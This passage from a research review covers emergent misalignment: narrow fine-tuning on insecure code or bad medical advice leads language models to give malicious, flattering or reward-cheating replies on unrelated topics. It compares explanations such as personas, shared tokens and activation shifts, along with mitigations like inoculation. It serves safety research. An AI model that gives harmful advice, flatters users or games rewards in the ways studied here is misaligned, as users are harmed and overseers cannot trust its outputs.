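| Method | All replies | Prose replies |
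|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3 | At most 1.6 |

The second column matters because many of the models answered general questions with code. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, only 26% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's replies were prose. So full fine-tuning spread the habit of writing code to general questions, but it did not spread malice.

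The pattern does not hold for all models or data. The 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models gave misaligned replies at most about 2% of the time at every rank, but about 22% of the 32B model's replies were misaligned after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

The effect of narrow training also depends on the exact state of the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) ran the same insecure-code training on copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned, and others became slightly safer.

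#### Data format and test questions

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, showed that the format of training data can matter as much as its content. They rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the meaning the same, and the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions.

They also tested whether they could predict, before training, which prompts would get harmful answers. For 822 real user prompts, they measured how far the starting model's internal activations were from its average activations on the training prompts. After training, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the correlation for single prompts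 is probably weaker.

Misalignment rates depend heavily on the choice of test questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared question sets, including one of 1,414 questions of the kind users commonly ask, and found that the questions from the original study almost always produced the most misaligned answers. A rate of 20% on the original questions could therefore overstate how often an ordinary user would see the problem.

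#### A line between training and test behaviour

The spread is partly predictable once researchers have measured it for a given pair of topics. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic, then measured how often they did so on that topic and on others. For each pair of topics, the results for all the models fell close to one line:

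Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on trained topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would also give them to about 31% of questions on the new topic. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to about 50% of questions on the new topic. With a smaller β, the rate on the new topic rises less as the rate on medical questions rises.

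When changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour beyond the training task, it was mainly because the models had learned less of that behaviour. For skills, by contrast, a lower learning rate often protected old abilities with little loss in the new one.

Training only the last three layers changed the slope, β. When the model was trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. But flattery spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

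The line is also less reliable for a new model. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's results from those of the others, the line typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe behaviour and 94% in flattery.

### Is a general habit easier to learn than a conditional one?

Suppose the training data contain only bad medical advice. A model could learn to give bad advice about everything or only about medicine. Both solutions fit the data equally well, but the second also requires the model to learn to limit its bad advice to medicine. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the first, more general solution was easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability.

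Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training to see whether a model could learn to give risky financial advice equally well with less harm to its behaviour elsewhere. No run was clearly better. This fits the idea that models readily learn the general habit, although other changes to the training might have worked.

The results for different LoRA ranks also fit this explanation. A low-rank update may have too few weights to learn a separate rule for insecure code, so training strengthens a broad tendency that the model already has. With more weights, the model can learn the narrow habit without strengthening the broad tendency. To check this, Drake and Eberstadt found a direction in the model's activations that separates misaligned replies from aligned ones. LoRA training on insecure code changed the weights along this direction 3.7 times as much as expected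 by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code and 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on insecure code.

They also tried inoculation, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. The request accounts for the bad answers, so training on them is less likely to make the model generally malicious. Misaligned replies fell from 4.75% to zero. The educational framing in Betley's comparison dataset may have worked in the same way.

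The main difficulty for this explanation is that bad medical advice spread to other topics even under full fine-tuning, which gives the model plenty of weights for learning to give bad advice only on medical questions. Drake and Eberstadt suggest this happened because medical advice is closer than code to the general test questions, which agrees with the distances that Li and colleagues measured.

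#### Does the model adopt a bad character?

Many researchers describe the general habit as a persona, a character the model learned to imitate from its pretraining text. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, became more active after training on bad advice. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned replies, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made such replies less common. The feature therefore affects behaviour and is not just a side effect of training.

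A few training examples in the prompt can bring out a trait similar to the one fine-tuning produces, without changing any weights. Graham and colleagues tested this with data from another study, in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 to claim to be conscious. The fine-tuned model showed the related attitudes in 31.5% of replies on average, and the original model did so in 27.4% with ten of the training examples in its prompt. This suggests that fine-tuning often selects a trait the model can already express.

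Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. They argue that a model that had become an evil character would be evil on all kinds of question. When they told the starting models to act evil, a question's distance from the training data had almost no correlation, on average, with the harmfulness of the answer. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the correlation on the same questions was −0.75, meaning that answers tended to be less harmful the further a question was from the training data.

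They also tested whether different datasets produce the same internal change. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned replies 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. So there is probably no single direction that controls misalignment. The two groups' results are compatible if a model has several related traits and each shows more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data, but this is an inference from separate experiments.

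### Do shared tokens carry the behaviour?

Prompts to a chat model share some tokens whatever the user asks. These usually include markers that open the user's turn and the reply, and often a standard instruction before both. *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026) proposes that the model learns to associate new behaviour with these shared tokens during fine-tuning.

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to link bad advice to the marker that comes before every reply. The word "aspirin" appears in a few training examples, but the marker appears in all of them. A weight change that makes the marker lead to bad advice therefore lowers the loss on every example, so training keeps reinforcing it. The same marker comes before the reply to a question about holidays, so the model would give bad advice there too.

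Several findings are relevant to this idea, but none tests it in isolation. Changing the prompt format restored only one of the two writing skills that Yang and colleagues' review-trained Llama 2 had lost. Drake and Eberstadt found misalignment with a plain-text prompt format as well as with Qwen's chat format, so misalignment does not require the special chat markers. But the plain format was also the same in training and testing, so the behaviour could have become tied to that format instead.

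*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests that how a model processes the shared text matters more than the text itself. The researchers put a prefix describing a character, such as a playful mentor, before each prompt and trained the model to behave in a certain way when it was present. In some runs, they first used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train the model to reply with the prefix as it normally would without it. After this step, the behaviour they trained next spread further beyond the prefix in all nine conditions. When that behaviour was cheating on rewarded tasks, a measure of how far it stayed confined to the prefix fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

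The prefix had the same words with and without the extra step, so shared words alone can't explain the difference. The behaviour seems to spread when the model treats the training context much like its normal one. But a forum post, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, describes behaviour that becomes tied to a pattern in the training prompts and appears much more strongly when that pattern is present. A test without the pattern could then miss most of the change.

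A model's behaviour can depend even on parts of a prompt that a person would ignore. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of their test questions, the average harm score for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. These tokens were not shared with the training data, so the result does not directly support the hypothesis.

A direct test would be to train a model with one prompt format and then test it with another that has no tokens in common. If the behaviour disappeared, that would be strong evidence that it depends on tokens shared between the training and test prompts.

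### A constant bias in the activations

Narrow training can also add nearly the same shift to a model's activations on every input, including text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for this shift in 33 narrowly trained models. They gave each fine-tuned model and its starting model 10,000 unrelated texts, then calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

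δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − starting activation)

They translated δ into words with a tool that finds the tokens an activation most resembles. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these tokens included "Culinary". Adding a scaled-up δ to the activations made the same model write about baking when the user had asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

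Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely whatever the input. To test this, they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned activations that lies along δ with the starting model's values. This made predictions on the training documents worse in all three models tested. On unrelated text, it improved predictions for the Qwen and Llama models but not for Gemma, whose activations had changed so much that almost any such replacement did some damage.

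The explanation also predicts that more varied data will weaken the shift. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten of the 40,000 training documents reduced the traces considerably, and adding two for every training document nearly removed them. With the added web text, the Llama model also learned the intended false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

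These causal tests used only models trained on false facts. Six models with emergent misalignment in the collection also had readable traces in their activations, but the researchers did not show that the constant shift causes malicious replies. For example, a shift towards financial vocabulary might make a model mention shares more often without making its advice worse.

The shift could still connect the other two explanations. A general habit doesn't depend on the prompt, so the model can store it as a change that is always present, and tokens shared by every prompt would be a natural place to add it. Palit and colleagues found something similar in their experiment on forgotten facts, where a shared shift in the answer scores hid facts that were still in the model. No one has yet tested all three explanations on the same models.

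### Why skill can stay narrow while behaviour spreads

Fine-tuning can teach a model habits that it can apply to any prompt, as well as skills that help only with tasks that require them. Every text-to-SQL example trains the model to reply with a query and to go straight to the answer, and it can do both in response to any prompt. But the examples give it no practice in reading table cells, which table questions require. Training on text-to-SQL could therefore change how the model answers table questions while teaching it little that helps with them.

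Parts of this account have direct support. Graham and colleagues' models expressed different views on many subjects after training but kept their general capabilities. Drake and Eberstadt's models answered general questions with code. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on long maths solutions improved reasoning but also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests.

Applying this to SQL and tables is an inference, because no one has measured both skill and unrelated behaviour in the same SQL-tuned models. It is also unclear whether a habit of writing queries spreads by the same mechanism as malicious advice. The SQL-tuned model practised writing queries directly, whereas a model that suggests robbing a bank after training on bad car-maintenance advice must have connected that advice with something broader, since bank robbery appears nowhere in the dataset.

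It is also hard to tell the two kinds of transfer apart from a test score, because exact-match scoring can make a change in behaviour look like a loss of skill. If this account is right, adding ordinary conversations to the SQL training data should make the model answer fewer table questions with queries, but should not make it better at reading tables.
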